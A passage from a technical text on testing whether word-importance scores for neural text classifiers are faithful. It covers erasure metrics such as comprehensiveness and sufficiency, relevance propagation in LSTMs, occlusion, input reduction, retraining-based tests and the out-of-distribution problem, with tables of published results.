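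The result can contain several subsets with no words in common. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three such subsets, each of which led a neural network to predict a positive rating for aroma. Removing just one of them might have left the prediction unchanged.

In the earlier review, where either "dull" or "boring" was enough for a negative label, each adjective is a sufficient subset by itself, and the experimenter has to remove both to change the label. If the network needed both adjectives, the pair would be the sufficient subset, and removing either one would change the label. More generally, if no word counts against the class, a set whose removal changes the label has to include at least one word from every sufficient subset. If there are three sufficient subsets that don't overlap, the experimenter therefore has to remove at least three words.

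### Removing words in order of their scores

Most published tests of word scores rank the words of a text by score, remove the top-ranked words in steps and record how much the output falls at each step, instead of searching for a set of words to remove. If the scores are accurate, the output should fall quickly.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, summarise the falls in one number, the area over the perturbation curve. Write $R_k$ for the words removed by step $k$ and $p$ for the probability of the originally predicted class. With $K$ steps, the comprehensiveness of a ranking is

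$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\,p(X) - p(X_{\setminus R_k})\,\big].$$

DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. If the probability falls by 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, comprehensiveness is 1.5/6 = 0.25, because the formula also counts the intact text, where the fall is 0. For sufficiency, they replace $p(X_{\setminus R_k})$ with $p(R_k)$, the probability when the network receives only the marked words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

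The next table gives their results for two bidirectional LSTMs that use attention. The movie network receives word representations from BERT. The other network predicts from medical articles whether a treatment had an effect. These articles are several thousand words long, which is too long for BERT. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text.

| Source of the ranking | Movie reviews: comprehensiveness | Movie reviews: sufficiency | Medical articles: comprehensiveness | Medical articles: sufficiency |
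|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

On the movie reviews, every method clearly beat a random order. Attention weights gave the most plausible ranking, the one that agreed best with the passages people had marked as evidence. LIME's ranking was more faithful, since removing its top words lowered the probability more.

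On the medical articles, hardly any ranking affects comprehensiveness. The network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) is only 0.43 there, compared with 0.97 on the movie reviews. DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences between rankings tend to be small when the network performs poorly. The negative sufficiency values mean the network became more confident when it received only the marked words.

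### Relevance propagation in an LSTM

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, used ranked removal to test a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the score of a class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. If $z_j$ is a sum of terms $z_i w_{ij}$ and has relevance $R_j$, each input receives

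$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

In practice, the formula also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. In the network that always keeps half of its state, the final state of 3 consists of 2 from the previous state and 1 from the third word, so these receive relevances of 2 and 1. The previous state came equally from the first and second words, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1 for each, and every word ends up with the amount it contributed.

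An LSTM also multiplies numbers by gates. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance of such a product to the number being multiplied and none to the gate. They argue that the size of the product already reflects the gate's influence. But this rule doesn't account for the way changing a word can change later gates. In the network that keeps more of a low state, the rule would still give the first two words a relevance of 1 each, although blanking either one lowers the final state by only 0.2.

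Arras and colleagues tested the method on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five sentiment classes. The LSTM labels 46.3 per cent of the test sentences correctly. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and replaced up to five words in each with zero vectors. In correctly labelled sentences, they removed the words that scored highest for the true class first, which should lower accuracy. In wrongly labelled sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise it.

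Relevance propagation had the largest effect in both tests. Ranking words by the squared length of the gradient did worse than a random order on the wrongly labelled sentences. A squared length is never negative, so the lowest scores went to words that hardly affect the output, such as "of" and "that", rather than to words that count against the true class.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared more methods on the same LSTM and the same 1,849 sentences. They deleted one, two or three words per sentence and put the resulting change in accuracy, $\Delta$, on a common scale:

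$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}.$$

Random removal therefore scores 0, and the ranking from occlusion scores 100. Occlusion sets each word's vector to zero in turn and measures how far the class probability falls. If random removal lowered accuracy by 5 points and occlusion lowered it by 25, a method that lowered it by 20 would score 75.

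| Source of the ranking | Highest scores first, correctly labelled sentences | Lowest scores first, wrongly labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, fall in class probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, fall in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Relevance propagation, none to the gate | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | −3 | 3 |
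| Random order | 0 | 0 |

On the correctly labelled sentences, relevance propagation and contextual decomposition (which separates a phrase's own contribution from that of its context) do about as well as occlusion. Standard deviations in that column are as high as 16, so the order of the top four methods means little. Relevance propagation also takes as little compute as gradient × input.

The success of layer-wise relevance propagation depends on its rule for gates. If gates receive half of the relevance, the ranking is no better than chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats such rules as assumptions that researchers should report along with the scores. It cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

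The methods differ more on the wrongly labelled sentences, where occlusion measured by class probability scores twice as high as any other method. A class score doesn't account for the competing classes, so methods that use it can miss a word that supports the true class a little and a wrong class a lot. Removing that word would lower the true class's score but raise its probability. Relevance propagation's high score on correctly labelled sentences is therefore mainly evidence that it finds words that support a prediction.

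These results also evaluate each method as a whole, so a method that scores well across 1,849 sentences may still be wrong about a particular phrase such as "cause of".

### Why occlusion has an advantage

Occlusion has an advantage because it ranks words by almost the same quantity that the test measures. If a test removes one word per sentence, occlusion has already tried every word and chosen the one with the largest effect. Any side effect of the removal then affects both the ranking and the test result. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this. In their experiments, occlusion set word vectors to zero while the test deleted words, but they got similar results when the test used zeros too.

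Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that no ranking can beat occlusion on two common measures. One is the correlation between the scores and the effects of removing words one at a time, which is perfect for occlusion by construction. The other is how often removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. The proof for the second measure holds for two classes but not for more. For example, if three classes have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, removing one word might change them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and removing another might change them to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. Occlusion ranks the first word higher because removing it lowers the predicted class's probability more, but only removing the second word changes the label.

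Occlusion's advantage shrinks when the test removes many words, because the effect of removing them together is no longer the sum of their separate effects. Zhou and Shah tested a transformer on film-review sentences, removing words in ranked order until none were left. Occlusion reached a comprehensiveness of 0.51, compared with 0.68 for LIME, which accounts for combinations of removed words, and 0.22 for a random order.

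Zhou and Shah also searched directly for the ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search builds rankings from the top, one word at a time, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.74, higher than any of the standard methods. They conclude that researchers who accept the metric as a definition of a good explanation might as well optimise it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) likewise searches for the best set of words at several fixed sizes.

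If a ranking is chosen to maximise a metric, its score on that metric isn't evidence of anything else. Zhou and Shah therefore checked their rankings on other tests and found that the rankings also did well on average. Manipulating the model is a more serious problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an added step that detects what kind of input the model has received and adjusts the output to match. On the medical articles from ERASER, this step raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2 per cent. A random ranking doesn't identify important words, so high comprehensiveness alone is weak evidence that a ranking does.

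### Comparing curves from different networks

Edin and colleagues identify a problem that affects honest comparisons too. Consider two linear functions of four words, the first with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the words are ranked perfectly for both functions, removing them in order lowers the first output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75, and the second by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second function gets a better result only because it relies on fewer words.

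Interactions can distort the comparison even more. The best possible ranking gives an average fall of 0.60 for the earlier function that needs one word of each pair, while the worst possible ranking gives 0.65 for the function that needs both words. A researcher who compared these numbers would conclude that the worst explanation of the second network was more faithful than the best explanation of the first.

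Edin and colleagues therefore measure where a result lies between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same network and text:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}} .$$

A text of 12 words has 479 million possible rankings, so they find the exact limits only for short texts and use a search like Zhou and Shah's for longer ones. The limits varied widely across twelve transformer classifiers. On the same short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw value of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second.

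Normalising the values often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the scoring methods within a model. The comparison by Arras and colleagues involves a single LSTM, so this problem does not undermine it. Comparing an LSTM with a GRU, or two LSTMs trained from different random starting points, would require normalised values. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared raw values across models.

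The number of words a test removes can also favour one method over another. Arras and colleagues removed the same number for every method, but some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these tests keep more words for a method with higher scores overall, which can improve its result even if it chooses words no better.

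Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The test would keep 1.5 words on average for the first method and 2.4 for the second. Raising the second method's scores to the power of about 3.3 changes them to 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. The words stay in the same order, but the test now keeps 1.5 of them on average. Huang and Chan then repeat the test for different values of $\pi$. They use large transformer language models, but the correction needs only the scores, so it would also work for an LSTM.

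### Removing the least important words

Input reduction removes the least important words rather than the most important. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed one word at a time for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They estimated importance with gradient × input and recalculated it after every removal. To find shorter inputs, they considered up to five of the least important words for removal at each step and kept the most promising results.

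They applied this to three models that use LSTMs. The first answers questions about a paragraph from the SQuAD dataset by selecting a passage from it. The second takes two sentences from the SNLI dataset and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The third answers questions about photographs from the VQA dataset. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact.

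The shortened inputs averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The models' confidence fell only slightly on SQuAD and SNLI, and rose on VQA. In one case, the SQuAD model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did".

People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues gave separate groups of crowd workers the full or reduced versions of 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The last column of the table shows the workers' results on reduced inputs after further training of the models, explained below. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, which uses an F1 score that gives partial credit.

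| Task | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When workers chose between a reduced input and one of the same length made by removing words at random, they picked each close to half the time on most tasks. The words left after reduction therefore don't resemble the meaningful words that methods such as occlusion usually pick out.

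In an example from Feng and colleagues, a paragraph describes where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method removes "Broncos" first, which makes the question unanswerable because nothing else in it identifies the team. The model still gives the right answer with nearly the same confidence until only "practice", "Super", "did" and a question mark remain. In this case, the low importance of "Broncos" correctly reveals a fault in the model.

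Removing a word can also abruptly change the importance of the remaining words. In another question, removing just the least important word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Tests that rank words once, on the intact sentence, can't account for such changes.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability, but it never teaches the model to be uncertain about a meaningless input. They therefore trained the models further with the objective

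$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary inputs $x$, and the second rewards high entropy $H$ on reduced inputs $\tilde x$. Entropy is highest when all the answers have equal probability, so the second sum discourages confident predictions from a word or two. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums.

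After this training, input reduction left 5.0 words for SQuAD, 2.2 for SNLI and 2.9 for VQA, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Workers were more accurate on the new reduced inputs, except in the "neither" class of SNLI, where their accuracy fell by about 2 points. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this benefit.

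The original SQuAD model still had the whole paragraph when the Tesla question was reduced to "did", so it might have selected the same passage with no question at all. Carter and colleagues' method accounts for this possibility by returning no subset when an average input already produces the same prediction. The equivalent check for input reduction is to run the model with an empty question and with other single words, because "did" matters only if it makes a difference compared with those.

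Newcomb and Kalita provide a partial check of this kind for their arithmetic network. They repeatedly removed the word whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, until the network gave a wrong answer. For the MaWPS problems that the network had originally solved, they had removed a median of 68.1 per cent of the words by that point, and a mean of 62.3 per cent. In one case, the network still found the right equation with 99 per cent confidence when only two numbers and the words "his", "each", "his" and "many" were left. But accuracy fell from 85.7 to 12.2 per cent when Newcomb and Kalita removed everything except the numbers from all the problems, so the network did need some of the words.

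In one example problem, Emily's father gives her more cards, Bruce has some apples, and the network must find how many cards Emily has. The network still solved the problem without "more", "gives" and "cards", but failed once "Bruce" was removed. It may have relied on the name to leave the number of apples out of the sum.

Newcomb and Kalita warn that the network was extremely confident about almost every input, including those it got wrong. In the example about Emily, confidence changed by less than 0.00001 over the first eleven removals, so the order of removal may have been close to arbitrary. The shortened problems still show that the network did not need the removed words, and a better order might have allowed even more to be removed.

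## When the damaged sentence is unlike anything the network was trained on

Input reduction can leave a network confident about a few words that mean nothing to a reader. Conversely, a network may change its prediction because the damaged sentence is strange, even if the missing words carried little of the evidence. Suppose an experimenter blanks "cause of" in the demolition sentence and the probability of the cause-effect relation falls by half. The network may have lost the evidence it relied on, but some of the fall may come from the gap itself, because none of its training sentences had blank steps in the middle.

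Researchers describe an input unlike the training data as out-of-distribution. The objection applies to most kinds of corruption, because deletion often breaks the grammar, a zero vector corresponds to no word, and random words rarely fit. It is hard to check on real text because nobody knows in advance which words a network uses, but arithmetic tasks avoid this difficulty.

### Adding and subtracting with one hidden unit

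Besides the LSTMs that add two numbers, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to subtract one number from another. Each item in a sequence is a pair of numbers, one of which is always 0. At two random positions the other number is in the top row, and everywhere else it is in the bottom row, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For this sequence, an addition network should output 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and a subtraction network 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The values in the bottom row should not affect either output.

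For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, on sequences of 4 to 10 items, then tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. All of them solved their task almost exactly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. A sound scoring method should therefore give the entire score to the two relevant positions. The table shows the percentage of the total score, ignoring signs, that each method gives them. The last two columns show the correlations between the scores at those positions and the numbers there in the subtraction task, which should ideally be 1 and −1.

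| Method | Addition: share | Subtraction: share | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 99.8 | 25.4 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Gradient × input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Relevance propagation, none to the gate | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | 54.1 | 42.3 | 0.08 | −0.29 |

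Occlusion, which sets both numbers of an item to zero, is nearly perfect for addition and fails badly for subtraction. In subtraction, the two positions get 25.4 per cent of the score, not far above the roughly 15 per cent they would get if every position had the same score.

Addition doesn't depend on order, so a network can sum the top row, in which case a missing number adds 0. For subtraction, the network also has to register whether it has already read the first number, and it must store both this fact and the number in a single unit. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion probably fails because every training sequence had two relevant numbers, so the network has no reliable response to a sequence with only one.

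That could explain errors at the two relevant positions, but the low share comes from large scores at the other positions, where blanking an item leaves both relevant numbers in place. The more likely problem there is the blank item itself. In the training data, every item has exactly one nonzero number, so a pair of zeros never occurs. A 0 in the bottom row occurs only at the relevant positions, so a network could learn to use it to detect a relevant number.

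An invented network shows how this could go wrong. Its state starts at 0 and stays unchanged whenever the bottom number is at least 0.5. When the bottom number is 0, the network adds the top number plus 2 to the state if the state is below 1.5, and subtracts that amount otherwise. The extra 2 shows that the network has already read the first number. On the sequence above, the state goes through 0, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so the final answer is correct.

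| Blanked item | Output | Score (0.3 minus output) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| Second (0.9 in the top row) | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3.5 | −3.2 |
| Fourth | 3.5 | −3.2 |
| Fifth (0.6 in the top row) | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Sixth | 2.3 | −2.0 |

Blanking the relevant items gives the correct scores, 0.9 and −0.6. Blanking any other item makes the network add or subtract an extra 2, and sometimes reverses its treatment of the numbers that follow. The relevant positions receive only 13 per cent of the total. The trained LSTMs may work differently, since their states change smoothly, but the example shows that a network can solve the task perfectly and still give absurd results under occlusion.

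Gradient × input works for this network because it depends only on small changes around the real input. Changing 0.5 to 0.51 in the bottom row has no effect, so that position gets a score of 0. Relevance propagation uses only the numbers from the intact run. But avoiding damaged inputs isn't enough, because contextual decomposition avoids them too and gives the relevant positions less than half of the total. Arras and colleagues suspect that its approximation becomes inaccurate when the gates are close to 0 or 1. Success here doesn't show that gradient × input is reliable in general, because the correct output is a linear function of the two relevant numbers, which suits the method. Arras and colleagues treat the task as a necessary but not sufficient test of a method.

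The tasks also differ in how unusual a blank input of 0 is, which may partly explain why occlusion is worse at subtraction, apart from any effect of order. In the addition task, the numbers lie between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so 0 is in the middle of their range. In the subtraction task, they all lie between 0.5 and 1, so 0 is outside their range.

### Is the change in output real?

When occlusion changes the invented network's output from 0.3 to 3.5, the change is real and the experimenter caused it. Hase, Xie and Bansal accept this point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the cause of a drop in a trained model's confidence is never ambiguous, because only the input changed. Asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained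 on different data.

Their own objection is that people can misread the scores. A reader told that a word is important assumes the model learned from data to treat it as evidence. But on an unfamiliar input, the output also depends on choices that nobody meant to measure, such as the random initial weights. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then scores each word by replacing it with a mask token. Each score is the probability the model assigns to a sentiment class given the word, minus the probability it assigns given only a mask token. The training data contain no mask tokens, so they did not determine the second probability.

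The subtraction LSTMs support this argument. All 50 compute nearly the same function on ordinary sequences, but the share that occlusion gives to the relevant positions varies across them with a standard deviation of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for gradient × input. Occlusion uses only the networks' outputs, and these hardly differ on intact sequences, so the variation must come from the outputs on blanked sequences, which training did not constrain. The same comparison would be harder to interpret on real text, because networks with different starting weights may learn to rely on different words.

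### Retraining after each removal

One remedy is to train a new network on the damaged text. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter removes the highest-scoring tenth of every input from the training and test data, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with two tenths, three tenths and so on. If accuracy falls faster than it does with random removal, the scores identified useful information.

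ROAR has trouble with redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a scoring method might correctly report that the network relies on "great". After the removal of "great", a new network can learn the sentiment from "liked", so its accuracy stays high and the correct score looks wrong. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after every round. Their method, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

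1. Train a network on the current data and measure its performance on the test set.
2. Use this network to score the words of every text, with the correct label as the target.
3. Replace the highest-scoring words, another tenth of each text, with a mask token. Earlier masks stay in place.
4. Train a new network on the masked data and repeat until no words are left.

Once "great" is gone, the new network has to use "liked", so a faithful method should rank "liked" highly and the next round should mask it.

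To summarise the results, write $r$ for the share of masked words, $b(r)$ for performance after random masking and $p(r)$ for performance after masking by score. The summary is a ratio of areas:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 [\,b(r) - p(r)\,]\,dr}{\int_0^1 [\,b(r) - b(1)\,]\,dr}.$$

For example, suppose an experimenter masks none, a third, two thirds and all of the words. If accuracy is 90, 80, 70 and 50 per cent when the words are chosen at random, and 90, 60, 55 and 50 per cent when they are chosen by score, the ratio is 50 per cent. The ratio is 0 for a method no better than chance and negative for one that is worse.

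Madsen and colleagues tested bidirectional LSTMs with attention and the transformer RoBERTa on eight datasets, including film reviews, hospital records and the sentence pairs of SNLI. The bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of the story. The table gives the ratio as a percentage, averaged over five random starts. Integrated gradients, one of the methods, averages the gradient over 50 steps between an all-zero input and the real one.

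| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: gradient × input | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
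| bAbI, one sentence | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every dataset and model. For the LSTMs, integrated gradients give the best ranking on film-review sentences and the worst on the harder bAbI tasks. On SNLI they are worse than chance for the LSTM, but for RoBERTa they are the best of the methods that Madsen and colleagues tried. A result from a transformer may therefore not hold for a recurrent network, even on the same data. The same caution applies to the other remedies below, which researchers have tested mostly on transformers.

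Recomputing the scores makes a clear difference on the diabetes records, which average about 2,200 words and repeat a lot of information. Only the recursive version shows that gradients identify important words in these records.

Both versions leak the correct label, because the choice of masks depends on it. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. A method may mark "and" as important in positive reviews but not in negative ones. After masking, any "and" that remains shows that a review is negative, and the new network can learn to use this. Performance can then rise as more words are masked, as it did for RoBERTa on the three-sentence bAbI task. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

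A more basic objection is that the retrained network did not make the original predictions. Even if the first network relied on "dull" in the earlier review, the retrained one could learn to use "boring" instead. Equal accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the data still contain enough evidence without the masked word, not that the first network ignored it. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say their method evaluates a model architecture rather than a specific trained model.

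A fall in accuracy after retraining is more informative about the original network. If a relation classifier's output doesn't depend on "cause of" at all, the classifier will be equally accurate on data in which the phrase is masked, so a retrained one should be able to match it. If retrained networks consistently do worse, the original probably used the phrase, unless the masks simply made training harder. Equal accuracy after retraining doesn't show whether the original used it.

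### Training on incomplete sentences

Hase, Xie and Bansal prefer to train the network on incomplete texts before the test, so that the damaged texts in the test resemble its training data. To every training batch they add a second copy of each text, with the same label, in which only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words remain. They choose the remaining words at random because computing importance scores during training would take too long. Unlike ROAR, this method tests the same network that makes the predictions. On six datasets, the training lowered BERT's accuracy on intact text by an average of only 0.7 percentage points.

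One study measured how strange different corruptions are to a model by removing the same random words in several ways, so that any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. For ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, using a mask token or blocking attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Training on incomplete texts raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between methods.

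Training on incomplete text also changed the results of corruption tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, when random search was used to find the most important words, comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary BERT models and 31.6 for models with this training. Hase, Xie and Bansal conclude that strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1, so standard tests can overstate a word's importance.

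This is plausible, but the new training may also have changed what the models rely on. A model that often has to predict from a tenth of the words benefits from learning every available cue, so losing a few words should affect it less. The lower score would then be accurate for the retrained model, but the original model's higher score may also have been accurate. The remedy is therefore most useful to someone about to train a network and provides little information about an existing one.

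Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, offer a version for existing networks and test it on LSTMs and other models. They train a copy of the network further on inputs with random parts missing, then run the corruption test on the copy. They remove only a random selection of the marked words, never exceeding the share that was missing during the extra training. Because the training masks don't depend on importance scores, they can't leak the label as ROAR's masks can. The copy is still a different network, but it starts from the original's weights and probably stays closer to it than a network trained from scratch.

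To check whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew, so they added increasing amounts of random noise to scores from integrated gradients. A good test should rank the noisier scores as less faithful. They compared the rankings for LSTMs that classify text or sensor readings.

For film-review sentences, ordinary removal without any extra training already ranked the explanations perfectly when its results were averaged over all amounts of removed text. Zheng and colleagues consider the out-of-distribution problem negligible for their text LSTMs. The problem was serious for an LSTM that detects faults in boilers from 36 time steps of sensor data. When the test kept only the marked time steps, the correlation between its ranking and the correct one was 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for the new method. When the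 test removed the marked steps and kept the rest, all three methods ranked the explanations almost perfectly. This difference fits the objection, because keeping only a few steps usually damages an input much more than removing a few.

Removing a phrase such as "cause of" could still give misleading results despite the good result on text, because telling informative scores from noise is easier than measuring the effect of one phrase accurately. Sentiment also resembles the addition task, since a network can get most sentences right by summing the evidence from separate words. Relation classification is closer to subtraction because order matters. For example, "demolition caused terror" and "terror caused demolition" need different labels. An experimenter could check a relation classifier by blanking words that should make no difference, such as an adverb far from both nouns. Large effects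 would suggest the same kind of failure that Arras and colleagues found.

### Blanking part of a word's vector

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to make the damage milder. Instead of removing whole words, they set some of the numbers in every word's embedding to zero, choosing more of them for words with higher scores. Write $a_i$ for the score of word $i$, between 0 and 1, and $x_i$ for its embedding. The altered embedding is

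$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i ,$$

where each element of $e_i$ is randomly 0 or 1. For soft comprehensiveness, the probability of a 1 is $1 - a_i$, so an embedding of 300 numbers with a score of 0.8 keeps about 60 of them. For soft sufficiency the probability is $a_i$, and the same embedding keeps about 240. Soft comprehensiveness then compares the fall in the predicted class's probability with the fall from an all-zero input:

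$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; p(X) - p(X')\big)}{\max\big(0,\; p(X) - p(\text{all zeros})\big)} .$$

Soft sufficiency is 1 minus the same ratio, so for both measures a higher value is better. The method needs no cut-off between marked and unmarked words.

Zhao and Aletras tested the measures on four datasets with transformers of the BERT family, counting how often a real method's scores were rated better than random scores. With soft comprehensiveness this happened in 52.9 per cent of comparisons, against 39.4 per cent with the ordinary version. For soft and ordinary sufficiency the figures were 46.2 and 34.9 per cent. The soft versions are clearly better, but choosing at random would give 50 per cent if there were no ties. Either the measures are weak or many of the real methods' scores are hardly better than random ones, and this experiment can't show which.

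The formulas also reward high scores regardless of their order. If a method gives every word a score of 1, soft comprehensiveness sets the whole text to zero and soft sufficiency leaves it intact. Both measures then reach their maximum, even though the scores don't distinguish between words. Uniformly high scores may explain one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news report about the American softball team. Integrated gradients gave all its words similar scores but achieved 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores. Giving all methods the same average score first, as Huang and Chan do for a similar test, would remove this advantage.

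It is also unclear how much milder the damage is. An embedding with half its numbers set to zero corresponds to no word, and an LSTM would compute its gates from such unfamiliar vectors at every step of the sentence, not only at a few. Researchers still use the soft measures for transformers. For example, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applies them to four BERT-based models and GPT-2 to avoid testing explanations on out-of-distribution inputs.

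### Edits written by a language model

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to replace words with others that fit. Input marginalisation averages over likely substitutes, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the prompts of large language models. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024), a second language model instead writes a single fluent edit.

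They first train this model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To test a scoring method, they mask the 10 per cent of words it scores highest and have the editor fill the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10 per cent and try again, up to half of the text. They consider a method more faithful if it needs fewer masked words to change the prediction.

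Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use two versions of the transformer Gemma-2b as classifiers. One had further training on each dataset, and the other is a general version that follows instructions. They measure how unusual an edited text is by the probability that the classifier itself assigns to it. They call a text out-of-distribution if it is less probable than 99 per cent of the original sentences, so about 1 per cent of intact sentences would qualify. The table gives the percentage of film-review sentences that qualify after their highest-scoring words are replaced, averaged over replacing 10 to 50 per cent of the words. The scores here come from occlusion.

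| Replacement | Gemma trained on film reviews | General Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Edit by Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Edit by GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Deletion | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| Mask token | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8 | 97.3 |

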